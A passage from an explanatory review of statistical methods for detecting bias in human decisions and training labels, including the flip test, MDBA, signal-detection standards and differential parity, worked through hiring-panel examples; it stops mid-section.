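By the second equation, the women's scores add up to 350, the number of women the panel accepted. Subtracting this equation from the first shows that the men's scores add up to 500, the number of men the panel accepted. Dividing each total by 1,000 gives average scores of 0.35 for women and 0.50 for men, which equal the panel's acceptance rates.

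The result holds whatever the other features are, even if the model fits individual applicants imperfectly. A logistic regression on test result and sex has only three coefficients, so it can't match all four acceptance rates in the example. It gives qualified men a score of 0.794 instead of 0.8 and qualified women 0.606 instead of 0.6, but the errors cancel out within each sex. The gap in average scores therefore equals the gap in the panel's acceptance rates, which an analyst could calculate directly from the decisions.

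The algebra applies to scores, not to decisions made with a threshold, and it is exact only for the cases used in training. It fails if the software adds a penalty for large coefficients, as many programs do by default. In the example, a penalty would pull γ towards zero and make the model's gap smaller than the panel's. The result also depends on the type of model. *An Extension of the Blinder-Oaxaca Decomposition Technique to Logit and Probit Models* (Fairlie, 2006) notes that the average predicted probability must equal the average outcome in a logistic regression with an intercept. In a probit model, a close relative based on the normal distribution, the two are only approximately equal.

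More flexible models behave in much the same way if they predict well. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, studied models that simply minimise their prediction error, with no fairness rule added. They asked how far such a model is from being calibrated for each group, which means, for example, that 60 per cent of the women with a score of 0.6 have a positive label. They proved that

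calibration gap ≤ 4 √((L − L*) / κ)

where L is now the model's expected loss on new cases, L* is the lowest loss achievable with the features and the group known, and κ is a constant that depends on the type of loss (it is 1 for squared error). As a model approaches the best possible predictions, its average score in each group therefore approaches the share of positive labels in that group. If those shares differ, the model's average scores must differ too.

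### Error rates with the panel's decisions as the yardstick

The true positive rate gap is meant to compare only deserving people, but if the analyst treats the panel's decisions as correct, it compares only people the panel accepted. The table shows the model's results at a threshold of 0.5, along with the rates the analyst would find if real qualifications were known.

| Rate | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
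| Model's true positive rate, against the panel's decisions | 0.80 | 0.857 |
| Model's false positive rate, against the panel's decisions | 0.20 | 0.308 |
| Model's true positive rate, against real qualifications | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Panel's true positive rate, against real qualifications | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Panel's false positive rate, against real qualifications | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Among the applicants the panel accepted, the model accepts only those who were qualified: 400 of the 500 men (0.80) and 300 of the 350 women (0.857). By this metric the procedure favours women by almost 6 percentage points, although the panel favoured qualified men by 20.

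The sign is wrong because of the panel's bias. The panel accepted fewer unqualified women than unqualified men, so a larger share of the women it accepted were qualified, and the model's decisions match the panel's for a larger share of them. The false positive rate misleads in the same direction. The model accepts all 200 qualified women the panel rejected, and each acceptance counts as a mistake in the woman's favour.

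Predictive parity, which is measured among the applicants the model accepts, comes closest to revealing the problem. The panel had accepted 80 per cent of the men in this group and 60 per cent of the women, the same as its rates for qualified men and women. But anyone who takes the labels as correct will conclude that the model accepts too many unqualified women.

The true positive rate gap can be zero even when the labels are heavily biased. Suppose the panel accepts every qualified man, 60 per cent of qualified women, and no unqualified applicants. A model that accepts exactly the qualified applicants will accept everyone the panel accepted, so its true positive rate is 100 per cent for both sexes. The bias appears only in the false positive rate, which is 0 for men and 29 per cent for women, so the gap again has the wrong sign. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves that, under this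 kind of label bias in general, the best possible classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the biased labels but violates equalized odds. This result is useful for training a fair model on such labels, but it also means that an analyst could find equal opportunity in a probe model even though the panel rejected 40 per cent of qualified women.

Biased reference labels have distorted results in studies of medical images, where two sets of labels sometimes exist for the same cases. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, trained a model to outline breast tumours in MRI scans. When they scored it against outlines by expert radiologists, its score was 0.040 lower for younger patients than for older ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they scored the same model against outlines drawn by software,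 the gap was 0.056, or 40 per cent larger. *False Confidence* (2026), a similar study of neck scans, found that automated labels made the measured gap smaller. Because biased labels can distort the gap in either direction, no standard adjustment can correct for them.

These studies had better labels to compare with than a panel's records. Ceccon et al. and Yu et al. both warn that bias can go unnoticed when the test labels have the same bias. This is the case when the labels come from a panel's records. Holding back some of the panel's decisions for testing does not help, because the same panel made them.

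### The flip test

The flip test can be used without a list of correct decisions. When the analyst changes "woman" to "man" in the example, a qualified woman's score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, a gain of 20 points, and an unqualified woman's rises from 0.1 to 0.2, a gain of 10. The average gain is 15 points.

The average gain from the flip test equals the selection-rate gap only because equal shares of the men and women are qualified. If only 30 per cent of the women were qualified, the panel would accept 25 per cent of them, and the selection-rate gap would be 25 points. The average gain from the flip test would be 13 points, and the other 12 would come from the smaller share of qualified women. Economists have long divided gaps in this way, and Fairlie adapted their method to logistic regression. He cautions that the part not explained by recorded characteristics also includes unmeasured group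 differences, so it is not a pure measure of discrimination.

Like the selection-rate gap, the flip test needs scores. With a threshold of 0.5, flipping sex in the original example changes no decisions, so the panel would seem unbiased. If the panel accepts only 45 per cent of qualified women, flipping sex changes the model's decision for every qualified applicant, which is half of all applicants.

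In *Bias in Machine Learning Software*, Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies (2021) used the flip test on decisions to look for bad labels. Their method, Fair-SMOTE, first adds synthetic examples so that each combination of group and label is equally common. It then trains a logistic regression, flips the sensitive attribute in every row, and deletes the rows whose prediction changes. In ten datasets, 3 to 19 per cent of rows failed the flip test before any balancing. They concluded that they had found biased labels, and models trained after the full procedure did have smaller gaps on fairness metrics.

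The conclusion about labels does not follow, because the test compares two predictions and does not use the row's label. It can therefore delete a correct label and keep a wrong one. In a logistic regression, flipping the attribute moves everyone's log-odds by the same amount, γ, and the prediction changes only for people close to the threshold. The share of rows that fail therefore depends partly on how many borderline cases the dataset contains. Most of the datasets also record events, such as loan defaults. In the heart disease data, 8 per cent of rows failed when the researchers flipped age, but older people do have more heart disease, and a model can learn this from unbiased labels.

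Two later methods bring the recorded label into the test:

- **Fair-SSL** trains one model on each group and keeps a label only if both models agree with it, as Chakraborty, Majumder and Tu (2022) describe in *Fair-SSL*. In the original example it would set aside the labels of 300 qualified applicants whom the panel refused, 200 of them women, and of 150 unqualified applicants whom it accepted, 100 of them men. The pattern reveals the bias, but the method can't tell which of the 200 women would have been accepted as men. The panel refused 100 qualified men too.
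- **FairLabel**, which two Amazon researchers proposed, trains a model on the advantaged group only and uses it to correct refusals in the other group. In the example it would change all 200 refusals of qualified women to acceptances. This overcorrects, because 55 per cent of the women would then have a positive label, against 50 per cent of the men.

Sengamedu and Pham (2023), in *FAIRLABEL*, criticise Fair-SMOTE for offering no measure of whether it works. They tested their own method on synthetic data to which they had added bias, and report that its corrections were right 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 71.9 per cent for a simpler model trained on both groups. Nobody can calculate such a figure for real records, because nobody knows which labels are wrong.

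Changing only one attribute can also create an artificial comparison. The survey *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points out that the flip test ignores any relationship between the sensitive attribute and the other features. Counterfactual fairness, a more demanding standard, also changes the features that the attribute influences. For example, if being a woman makes a career break more likely, changing a woman's record to a man's might also mean removing a career break. Analysts rarely know enough about what causes what to apply this standard.

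### Estimating uncertainty

Even a perfectly fair panel would rarely accept exactly the same share of two groups. If the 2,000 applicants are a random sample of the cases the panel might see, the standard error of the selection-rate gap is

√(0.50 × 0.50 / 1,000 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from about 11 to 19 points. With only 100 applicants of each sex, it would run from about 1 to 29 points.

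When a metric depends on a trained model, analysts usually use the bootstrap to retrain the model on different samples, each drawn at random from the records with repeats allowed. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) resample whole patients when several images come from the same person, because those images are not independent. Similarly, if ten managers made all 2,000 decisions, the analyst should resample managers, because another ten might behave quite differently.

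A stable result can still be wrong. In the original example, the model with a threshold of 0.5 would show no gap in almost every bootstrap sample, because the panel's acceptance rate for qualified women is safely above 50 per cent. The range would be narrow because the model is stable, even though the model fails to reproduce the panel's bias.

The neck-scan study shows how poor labels can make a result look more certain. When the model was scored against automated labels instead of expert ones, its scores varied less from scan to scan, so statistical tests could detect smaller differences. Eleven comparisons between age groups became statistically significant. *False Confidence* attributes them to a real but medically negligible age difference, which had been hidden by the greater variation in scores under the expert labels.

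### Which metrics detect planted label bias

The last step is to decide whether a given value indicates bias. In *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, Hinnefeld, Mammo and colleagues (2018) planted known bias in labels to see how different metrics would respond. They had records of about 130,000 US citizens, each with a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the person was to sign up for a state agency's services. They set the true label to positive for scores of at least 0.5. To plant label bias, they lowered the cut-off to 0.3 for white people and raised it to 0.7 for black people. They also planted sample bias by including more of the high-scoring white people than of the low-scoring ones.

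The researchers trained a penalised logistic regression on each version of the data and calculated six metrics, using the training labels as the yardstick where a metric needed one:

- the difference in average scores
- the difference in average residuals (prediction minus label)
- the true positive rate gap
- the false positive rate gap
- the selection-rate ratio
- normalised mutual information, which measures how much the predictions reveal about race

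The first experiment used only white people and assigned race labels at random, so that both groups had the same base rate. All six metrics were correctly lowest on the unbiased data, and all except the difference in residuals were highest on the data with both kinds of bias.

The second experiment kept the real race labels. Under the 0.5 cut-off, 54 per cent of the white people and 12 per cent of the black people had a positive label. All six metrics now indicated substantial bias even in the data with no added bias, and most barely changed when the researchers added label bias. Hinnefeld and colleagues conclude that none of the metrics could distinguish bias from a legitimate difference in base rates, and call detecting label bias in these conditions "extremely challenging".

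In later experiments, planted bias changed the metrics more, though the size of the change varied between datasets. *On the Cause of Unfairness* (2023) reports that adding group-dependent label errors to US census income data raised a model's selection-rate gap from 16 to 50 points and its true positive rate gap from 31 to 77. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) found that group metrics rose with planted bias in the same census data, but that the trend was less clear in German credit records.

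Ceccon and colleagues ran the closest experiments to a modern version of the 2018 study, using seven datasets and several types of model. Like Yu and Xi, but unlike Hinnefeld and colleagues, they measured error rates against unaltered labels. In the census data, the true positive rate gap between men and women was 8 points with no planted bias, 21 when they changed a fifth of the women's positive labels, and 55 when they changed all of them. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, however, the gap between white and black defendants was 17 points with no planted bias and 15 with the maximum.

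These results support the 2018 warning about reading a single value. In the census data, the gap between married and unmarried people was 36 points before Ceccon and colleagues planted any bias. In a collection of skin images, the gap between light and dark skin was only 28 points after they had changed every positive label in the disadvantaged group. An analyst who saw only these two numbers would probably suspect the census data instead of the skin images.

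Ceccon and colleagues also propose a measure that does not need unaltered labels. It compares groups by how reliably a model's scores rank positive cases above negative ones, on the theory that biased labels make one group harder to rank. The measure rose with planted bias in nearly every dataset, though only slightly in COMPAS. They offer no cut-off between mild and serious bias, and they acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data that reflect a real difference between groups.

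## The case for measuring human error against trusted labels

A gap in selection rates does not measure whether the decisions were correct. Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2024), in *Using machine bias to measure human bias*, therefore define bias as a difference between groups in the rate of a particular kind of error, and mostly use the true positive rate gap. Measuring that gap requires trusted labels, which are usually scarce. Their method, MDBA (machine-learning-based human decision bias assessment), uses probe models to make better use of a few hundred such labels.

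### Why errors instead of rates

Selection rates depend on base rates and are easy to manipulate. For example, the National Football League's Rooney Rule requires teams to interview minority candidates for senior jobs. Dong and colleagues point out that a team can meet such a quota by interviewing less qualified minority candidates.

Under their definition, a well-meaning decision maker who judges one group badly out of ignorance is also biased.

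### Where reference labels come from

Reference labels usually come from people with more expertise or more time than the decision makers. Dong and colleagues suggest using expert panels to check doctors, and professional fact-checkers to check members of the public who rate news stories online. A company could ask senior recruiters to study a pool of candidates without time pressure, then use their verdicts to check recruiters who have to work fast. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes a set of 300 images of white blood cells for which three specialists in blood disease at Vanderbilt University Medical Center supplied the correct labels.

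Experts are expensive, so it matters which cases they review. *Augmented Fairness* (Wang and Saar-Tsechansky, 2020) starts with a decision maker's past decisions and no reference labels, then buys labels a few at a time until the budget runs out, favouring cases where its model is most uncertain. The model then overrides some of the decisions with short rules. In one test on census data with a simulated decision maker, this cut the gap in true positive rates from 18 percentage points to 4, while the error rate rose from 16 to 17 per cent.

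Labels obtained this way would not suit MDBA, which assumes that the reference cases and the decision makers' own cases are random samples from the same population. The same problem would arise if a hospital convened expert panels mainly for difficult patients.

If the experts had judged the same cases as the decision makers, the analyst could count each decision maker's errors without a model. MDBA is for the more common situation in which the two groups judged different cases.

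### The four steps of MDBA

1. Train a separate probe model on each decision maker's past decisions.
2. Adjust each model's thresholds, separately for each group, until recall divided by precision equals the same constant, c, everywhere. Recall is another name for the true positive rate, and precision is the share of the model's acceptances that were correct. In this step, "correct" means that the model agrees with the decision maker.
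3. Use each model to predict how its decision maker would have decided the reference cases.
4. Calculate the true positive rate gap in those predictions, using the reference labels as the correct answers, and divide it by c.

The ratio in the second step is simpler than it looks. Let TP be the number of people whom both the model and the decision maker accepted, FP the number whom only the model accepted, and FN the number whom only the decision maker accepted. Then

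recall / precision = [TP / (TP + FN)] ÷ [TP / (TP + FP)] = (TP + FP) / (TP + FN)

The ratio c is the number of people the model accepted divided by the number the decision maker accepted. If c is 1, the model accepts as many men and as many women as the person did. The step therefore prevents the distortion in the hiring example, where a threshold of 0.5 made the model accept equal shares of men and women although the panel had not.

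Suppose c is 0.9, and a recruiter's model accepts 72 per cent of the deserving men in the reference set and 54 per cent of the deserving women. The model's gap is 18 percentage points, and dividing by 0.9 gives an estimate of 20 points for the recruiter.

Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky explain one way to choose c in *A Machine Learning-based Framework towards Assessment of Labelers' Biases*, which presents an earlier version of the method. They try a range of values on held-out decisions and keep the one that makes the models' true positive rates for one group most alike. In the later version, if several thresholds give the same ratio, the analyst can run the method with each and average the results. A wide spread among those results indicates uncertainty.

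### The two theorems

The first theorem is about ranking. If one decision maker's model has a larger true positive rate gap than another's at the same c, then that decision maker has the larger gap too. The second theorem is about size:

decision maker's gap = model's gap / c

Both theorems assume that each model has the correct functional form, meaning that it relates features to decisions with the same kind of formula the person follows.

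The proof begins with an identity that is true of any two sets of decisions. Let D be the person's decision, M the model's prediction and Y the reference label. Within each group,

P(M = 1 | Y = 1) / P(D = 1 | Y = 1) = P(M = 1 | D = 1, Y = 1) / P(D = 1 | M = 1, Y = 1)

The left side, which the analyst needs, is the model's true positive rate divided by the decision maker's. The right side is recall divided by precision among deserving people only. The analyst can't calculate the right side because nobody knows which people in the decision maker's own records were deserving.

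According to a lemma that fills this gap, M and Y are independent given D, and D and Y are independent given M. If so, conditioning on Y = 1 does not change the right side, which becomes c, the ordinary ratio of recall to precision, and both theorems follow.

### Why the lemma fails when decisions contain chance

The lemma's one-line proof relies on the claim that if the functional form is correct, the model's prediction equals the person's decision plus a constant. But predictions and decisions are all either 0 or 1, so the constant has to be 0 unless every decision was the same. The proof therefore assumes that the model matches every decision. Under that assumption, the lemma is true, but c is always 1 and the correction has no effect.

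Even a model with exactly the right form can fall short of this. The model of the hiring panel learned the panel's acceptance rates perfectly but was still wrong about one man in five.

The lemma is false for this panel. With a threshold of 0.5, the model accepts 80 per cent of the men the panel accepted, but 100 per cent of the qualified men the panel accepted. The lemma requires these figures to be equal.

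This holds beyond the example. Suppose a model accepts some people whom the decision maker refused. By the lemma, these people are exactly as likely to be deserving as everyone the decision maker refused, and as everyone the model accepted. The people whom both accepted are likewise as likely to be deserving as everyone the model accepted, and as everyone the decision maker accepted. Therefore, the people the decision maker accepted are no more likely to be deserving than the people the decision maker refused. The same follows if the model refuses people whom the decision maker accepted. So when a model is imperfect, the lemma can hold only if the decision maker's choices are unrelated to merit.

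The failure can affect the result. With c set to 1, the panel's model has to accept 500 men and 350 women. It accepts the 500 men who passed the test. The 500 women who passed all have the same score, so suppose it picks 350 of them at random. It then accepts 100 per cent of qualified men and 70 per cent of qualified women, so MDBA reports a gap of 30 points when the panel's real gap is 20.

The ranking can be wrong as well. A second panel might refuse every unqualified applicant and accept every qualified one except the quarter of qualified women who have taken a career break. A model can copy this rule exactly, so MDBA would correctly report a gap of 25 points. MDBA would then rank the first panel as more biased than the second, when it is actually less biased.

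Real decision makers, such as Goldberg's clinicians, usually resemble the first panel more than the second. The theorems guarantee nothing for them, though the estimates could still be close.

As with the selection-rate gap, the analyst can avoid the problem by averaging scores, but only over the deserving people in each group. The averages are 0.8 for men and 0.6 for women, which gives the correct gap of 20 points. This works if the scores are accurate and the decision maker had no unrecorded information about who was deserving.

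### How well MDBA did in simulations

Since the theorems cover so little, the case for MDBA rests mainly on simulations. Dong and colleagues used four public datasets on census incomes, credit card defaults, employee promotions and hospital readmissions. They kept the real features but generated new labels and decisions. To make the reference labels, they fitted a logistic regression to the original labels and marked the highest-scoring 20 or 30 per cent of each sex as positive, so men and women had the same base rate.

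The researchers then simulated ten decision makers for each dataset. All ten accepted about 95 per cent of deserving men, but their acceptance rates for deserving women ranged from 54 to 90 per cent, in steps of 4 points. The researchers supplied between 100 and 400 reference cases per group and repeated each experiment 20 times.

The simulated decision makers had one of two kinds of bias:

- **Correct ordering within the group:** the decision maker ranks women correctly but sets a higher bar for them than for men. Every woman who gets a yes is at least as strong as every woman who gets a no.
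- **Incorrect ordering within the group:** the decision maker also ranks women wrongly, by misusing some feature such as education. Weaker women can then get a yes while stronger ones get a no. Here the true positive rates for women ran from 50 to 90 per cent.

In practice, incorrect ordering might occur when an employer dislikes assertive leadership only in women, or when a doctor has learned to recognise a skin disease only on light skin.

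The researchers compared MDBA with three alternatives: the selection-rate gap; a model trained on the reference labels, which predicted the correct answers for the decision makers' own cases; and confident learning, a technique for finding wrong labels that assumes errors are random within each class. The table shows how far each estimate was from the true gap on average, in percentage points, for a strong and a weak result under correct ordering.

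| Method | Readmission, 30% positive, 400 reference cases per group | Credit, 20% positive, 100 reference cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| MDBA | 2.9 | 12.9 |
| MDBA without the second step | 3.0 | 18.4 |
| Selection-rate gap | 13.3 | 24.7 |
| Model of the reference labels | 10.3 | 11.5 |
| Confident learning | 25.2 | 22.2 |

For comparison, an analyst who ignored the data and reported no bias for anyone would be wrong by 23 points on average, and confident learning did about as badly. MDBA beat the selection-rate gap in all 64 combinations of dataset, base rate, kind of bias and number of reference cases, and it beat the model of the reference labels in 62. Its loss in the credit data was not statistically significant. MDBA probably has the advantage because each probe model learns from a large file of decisions, while a model of the reference labels learns from only a few hundred cases.

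The comparison with selection rates is somewhat unfair, however, because a selection-rate gap measures something else. If 20 per cent of women are deserving, wrongly refusing a further 20 per cent of the deserving women lowers the women's selection rate by only 4 points. The selection-rate gap could therefore rank the ten decision makers perfectly and still have a large error.

Dong and colleagues tested how well an earlier version of their method ranked decision makers by bias, using a correlation in which 1 means a perfect ranking. Under correct ordering, selection rates ranked them better than the method did in six of eight settings, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 against 0.77 to 0.98. Under incorrect ordering, the correlations were only 0.04 to 0.48 for selection rates and 0.84 to 0.98 for the method. These simulated decision makers accepted the right number of women but chose the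 wrong ones, which a selection rate can't detect. Reference labels are therefore most valuable when a decision maker misjudges people within a group. If the only problem is a higher bar for one group, and base rates are equal, counting acceptances is enough to identify the most biased decision makers.

Reference sets are also effectively smaller than their totals suggest, because the true positive rate uses only deserving people. If 20 per cent of cases are positive, 100 cases per group contain about 20 deserving women and 20 deserving men. For a decision maker who accepts 72 per cent of these women and 95 per cent of these men, the standard error of the gap is about 11 points, even if the model predicts every decision correctly. This sampling error alone could account for much of MDBA's error with small reference sets. On the credit data, the error was still 8.9 points with 400 cases per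 group, so those data were difficult for another reason as well.

Dong and colleagues ran MDBA without its second step, the threshold adjustment, to measure how much that step contributes. Even at a lenient 10 per cent significance level, the full method was significantly better in only 31 of the 64 settings. In the credit data with 20 per cent positive labels and 400 cases, the adjustment cut the error from 16.1 points to 8.9. In the readmission data with 30 per cent positive labels, it made almost no difference, and in a few settings the simpler version did slightly better. Dong and colleagues call the step crucial in most cases, which is a little stronger than these figures support.

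A more serious limitation is that no human made any of the decisions. The simulated decision makers judged women by applying a fixed cut-off to a score, with no random variation, and judged men correctly apart from a little random noise. The simulations therefore mostly avoided the condition that breaks the lemma. The researchers deliberately used the wrong functional form, creating the labels with logistic regression and training the probe models with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. But XGBoost is flexible enough to approximate a logistic rule closely, so this was a mild test. A harder test would use decision makers who sometimes decide identical cases differently.

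### Comparing standards instead of error rates

Facebook also checked human labels against experts' labels, but Bakalar and colleagues reject error-rate gaps as the measure of bias. They instead ask how strong the evidence must be before the decision maker says yes, and whether that standard is the same for each group.

They illustrate the difference with a doctor who has to decide which patients should have chemotherapy. An untreated cancer is four times as bad as unnecessary treatment, so the best rule is to treat anyone whose chance of cancer is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent, and the doctor applies this rule to everyone. In the example, 26 per cent of the women and 22 per cent of the men have cancer, and more of the men's cancers are in patients who seem at low risk. The doctor misses 22 per cent of the women's cancers and 43 per cent of the men's.

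This doctor has a 21-point bias against men under the definition behind MDBA, but none under Facebook's. Facebook's definition is more convincing as a judgement of the doctor, because closing the error gap would mean treating men whose risk is too low to justify it or leaving high-risk women untreated. The gap still shows that men would benefit more from a better diagnostic test.

Easy cases can also make error rates misleading. A reviewer who removes bullying from a social network will correctly leave up every post that says "Happy birthday!", so a group that posts many birthday wishes will have a low rate of wrongful removals even if the reviewer is harsh on its borderline posts. People can also game error rates, as they can interview quotas. If a platform promised equal rates of missed harassment, a group could flood it with obvious harassment that reviewers always catch, and the platform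 would have to become more lenient towards the group's other posts to keep the rates equal.

Nobody can observe a reviewer's standard directly, so Bakalar and colleagues estimate it with signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the 1940s and 1950s and have since applied to radar operators and medical diagnosis. In this model, a person forms an impression of a case's strength, called the signal, and says yes if the signal exceeds a threshold t. The signals follow two bell curves of equal width, one for cases where the correct answer is no and one for cases where it is yes. The distance between the centres of the curves, d′, measures how well the person can tell the two kinds of case apart.

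An analyst can work out both numbers from the error rates:

t = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR)

d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(1 − TPR)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a standard bell curve into a position on it. With the base rate p, the analyst can then calculate how likely the correct answer is to be yes for a case exactly at the threshold:

standard = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p) × exp(d′²/2 − t × d′))

Applied to the hiring panel, whose true and false positive rates were 80 and 20 per cent for men and 60 and 10 per cent for women, the formulas give:

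| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, t | 0.84 | 1.28 |
| Ability to tell cases apart, d′ | 1.68 | 1.53 |
| Standard | 50% | 69% |

The panel accepts a man if he is at least 50 per cent likely to be qualified, but a woman only if she is at least 69 per cent likely. It is also slightly worse at telling which women are qualified than which men are. These two findings are more informative than the 20-point gap in true positive rates because they separate a higher threshold from poorer judgement. The two faults need different remedies, and psychologists have found that people change their thresholds when their incentives change.

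The estimate depends on the two bell curves fitting the signals well. If some posts are obviously bullying, some are obviously harmless and the rest are ambiguous, the signals will have three peaks and the estimated standard will be wrong. A low d′ for one group is also hard to interpret. The group's cases may be harder, or the reviewer may care less about getting them right and rush through them. The latter would be a form of bias that the standard doesn't measure.

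Bakalar and colleagues report no results on real labels, so these papers contain no test of either their method or MDBA on human decisions. Their method also needs experts to judge some of the same posts as the reviewers. MDBA is less demanding in this respect, and an analyst could in principle use its models to estimate the error rates that the signal detection formulas require.

### Experts who share the bias

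Any of these methods can fail if the reference labels are themselves biased. For this reason, Dong and colleagues reject the common shortcut of treating the majority view of the people under examination as correct. If most of them believe the same stereotype, the majority will be wrong in the same direction. There is some evidence that combining people's judgements doesn't remove a shared error. The blood-cell data in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* show that a bias caused by very rare or very common cases can carry over from individuals to the combined judgement of a crowd.

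The paper proposes getting trusted labels from expert panels that work in conditions likely to reduce bias, with less time pressure, better deliberation and more expertise. This is reasonable, since research links time pressure to racial bias in medical decisions. But these conditions only make bias less likely, and the same paper cites studies in which expert physicians assessed heart patients differently by race and sex.

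Biased experts distort the measured gap more when they make the same mistakes as the people they are checking. Suppose a hiring panel accepts 400 of 500 qualified men and 300 of 500 qualified women, a gap of 20 percentage points. Experts review the same applicants and recognise all the qualified men but only 400 of the qualified women. If the experts overlook women for reasons unrelated to the panel's, the panel will have accepted about 240 of those 400 women, or 60 per cent, and the measured gap is still 20 points. If the experts and the panel both mark down women with career breaks, all 300 women the panel accepted may be among the 400. The panel's true positive rate for women then appears to be 75 per cent, and the gap shrinks to 5 points. Experts from outside the organisation, with different training and habits, are therefore a better check than senior colleagues who learned the job in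 the same place.

Dong and colleagues also claim, more modestly, that reference labels can be useful even if they only express an organisation's own goals and values. Such labels can show a company whether its recruiters treat women worse than its senior recruiters would, but not whether the senior recruiters are looking for the right things. The labels from Facebook's experts had the same limitation, because the experts' job was to apply a written policy correctly. Bakalar and colleagues treat the fairness of that policy as a separate question that comparing labels can't settle.

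## The case for comparing decision makers with each other

Expert reference labels are often unavailable, and people who disagree about what fairness requires may not accept the same labels. After the 2021 pilot study, Yu and Xi therefore turned to asking whether one set of decisions favours a group more than another set does. Yu and colleagues illustrate the disagreement about fairness with two colleges, one that ignores sex and race in admissions and one that admits the same percentage of every group. Neither policy is wrong, but a college usually cannot follow both.

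Metrics such as equalized odds already compare two sets of decisions, but they treat one set as correct, and the result can depend on which set that is. Suppose recruiter A satisfies equalized odds but not predictive parity when recruiter B's decisions are treated as correct, as in the earlier example with base rates of 50 and 20 per cent. If A's decisions are treated as correct instead, B's true positive rate is 80 per cent in one group and 50 per cent in the other, so B seems biased.

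### Differential parity

Two sets of decisions satisfy differential parity if the difference between them does not depend on the sensitive attribute:

(R₀(x) − R₁(x)) ⊥ A(x)

R₀(x) and R₁(x) are two people's decisions or ratings for the same case x, A is the sensitive attribute, and ⊥ means "is independent of". One person can be more generous than the other, as long as the difference is the same for every group.

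Suppose two recruiters rate the same eight applicants from 1 to 7:

| Applicant | Recruiter 0 | Recruiter 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| Woman 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Woman 3 | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| Woman 4 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Man 1 | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| Man 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Man 3 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Man 4 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

On average, recruiter 0 rates the women one point higher than recruiter 1 does and the men one point lower. Recruiter 0 therefore favours women by two points relative to recruiter 1 or, equivalently, recruiter 1 favours men by two points relative to recruiter 0. The ratings do not show which of them is right.

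Yu and colleagues use two statistics to judge such a difference. Welch's t measures whether it could easily be due to chance, and Cohen's d measures how large it is:

t = (Δ̄_women − Δ̄_men) / √(s²_women / n_women + s²_men / n_men)

d = (Δ̄_women − Δ̄_men) / s

Δ̄ is the average difference between the recruiters for a group, s² is the variance of those differences, n is the number of people in the group, and s is the standard deviation of the differences, pooled across both groups. In the example, t is 3.5 and d is 2.4. A t value at least this extreme would arise by chance about 1 per cent of the time (p ≈ 0.01). The 2026 journal version of *Differential Parity* counts a relative bias only if p is at most 0.05 and d is at least 0.2 in either direction, a size that statisticians conventionally call small. The threshold for d is useful because almost any difference becomes statistically significant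 in a large enough dataset.

These statistics compare only averages, so they test less than the definition requires. If recruiter 0 rated half of the women two points higher than recruiter 1 did and the other half two points lower, and the two agreed on every man's rating, both statistics would be zero.

**Relative statistical parity** is a weaker condition that does not pair the ratings. It requires the gap between a recruiter's average rating for women and average rating for men to be the same for both recruiters. In the example, the gaps again differ by two points. But without pairing, the test includes the full spread of the ratings, which run from 1 to 7 mainly because the applicants differ. This lowers t to 0.9 and raises p to about 0.4, so the two-point difference is no longer good evidence that the recruiters differ. The test has less statistical power, so it is more likely to miss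 a real difference. Its advantage is that the recruiters do not need to have rated the same people.

Yu and colleagues note in the 2023 version that, for yes-or-no decisions, the numerator of both tests is the difference between the two decision makers' selection-rate gaps. That difference can therefore be nonzero for reasons other than bias. With the same base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, a decision maker who was right 80 per cent of the time in each group had a gap of 18 points, and a perfect one had a gap of 30. Comparing the two would show a relative bias of 12 points, entirely because one is more accurate.

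Ratings have a similar problem if people use the scale differently. Suppose recruiter 0 gives strong applicants a 7 and weak ones a 1, while recruiter 1 gives them a 5 and a 3. If three-quarters of the women and a quarter of the men are strong, recruiter 0 will seem to favour women by two points more than recruiter 1 does, although both recruiters ignore sex and rank the applicants identically. An analyst can prevent this by rescaling each person's ratings to the same average and spread before comparing them.

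### Connecting decisions about different cases

Two people in an organisation seldom judge the same case, so their average decisions may differ only because their cases differ. Yu and colleagues make this criticism of a professional basketball study that concluded that white referees called more extra fouls on black players than black referees did. The referees officiated different games, and black players may have committed more fouls in the games with white referees.

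A probe model can fill in the missing decisions. The simpler of two methods, which Yu and colleagues call the **unbiased bridge**, has three steps:

1. Train a model, f, on recruiter 0's ratings of their own applicants, X₀.
2. Use the model to rate recruiter 1's applicants, X₁.
3. Test for differential parity between the model's ratings and recruiter 1's.

The method assumes that the model inherits all of recruiter 0's bias, an assumption Yu and colleagues call naive. Their **biased bridge** does without it. It measures the model's average error on recruiter 0's applicants, separately for each group, and subtracts that error:

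average of (R₀ − R₁) ≈ average of (f − R₁) over X₁ − average of (f − R₀) over X₀

For example, the average ratings might be:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter 0, own applicants | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Model, recruiter 0's applicants | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Model, recruiter 1's applicants | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Recruiter 1, own applicants | 4.0 | 4.3 |

With the unbiased bridge, recruiter 0 rates women 0.3 points higher than recruiter 1 would and men 0.2 points lower, a relative bias of 0.5. But compared with recruiter 0, the model underrates women by 0.2 points and overrates men by 0.1. After the biased bridge corrects for this, the differences between the recruiters are +0.5 for women and −0.3 for men, a relative bias of 0.8.

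Rearranging the formula shows what the model contributes:

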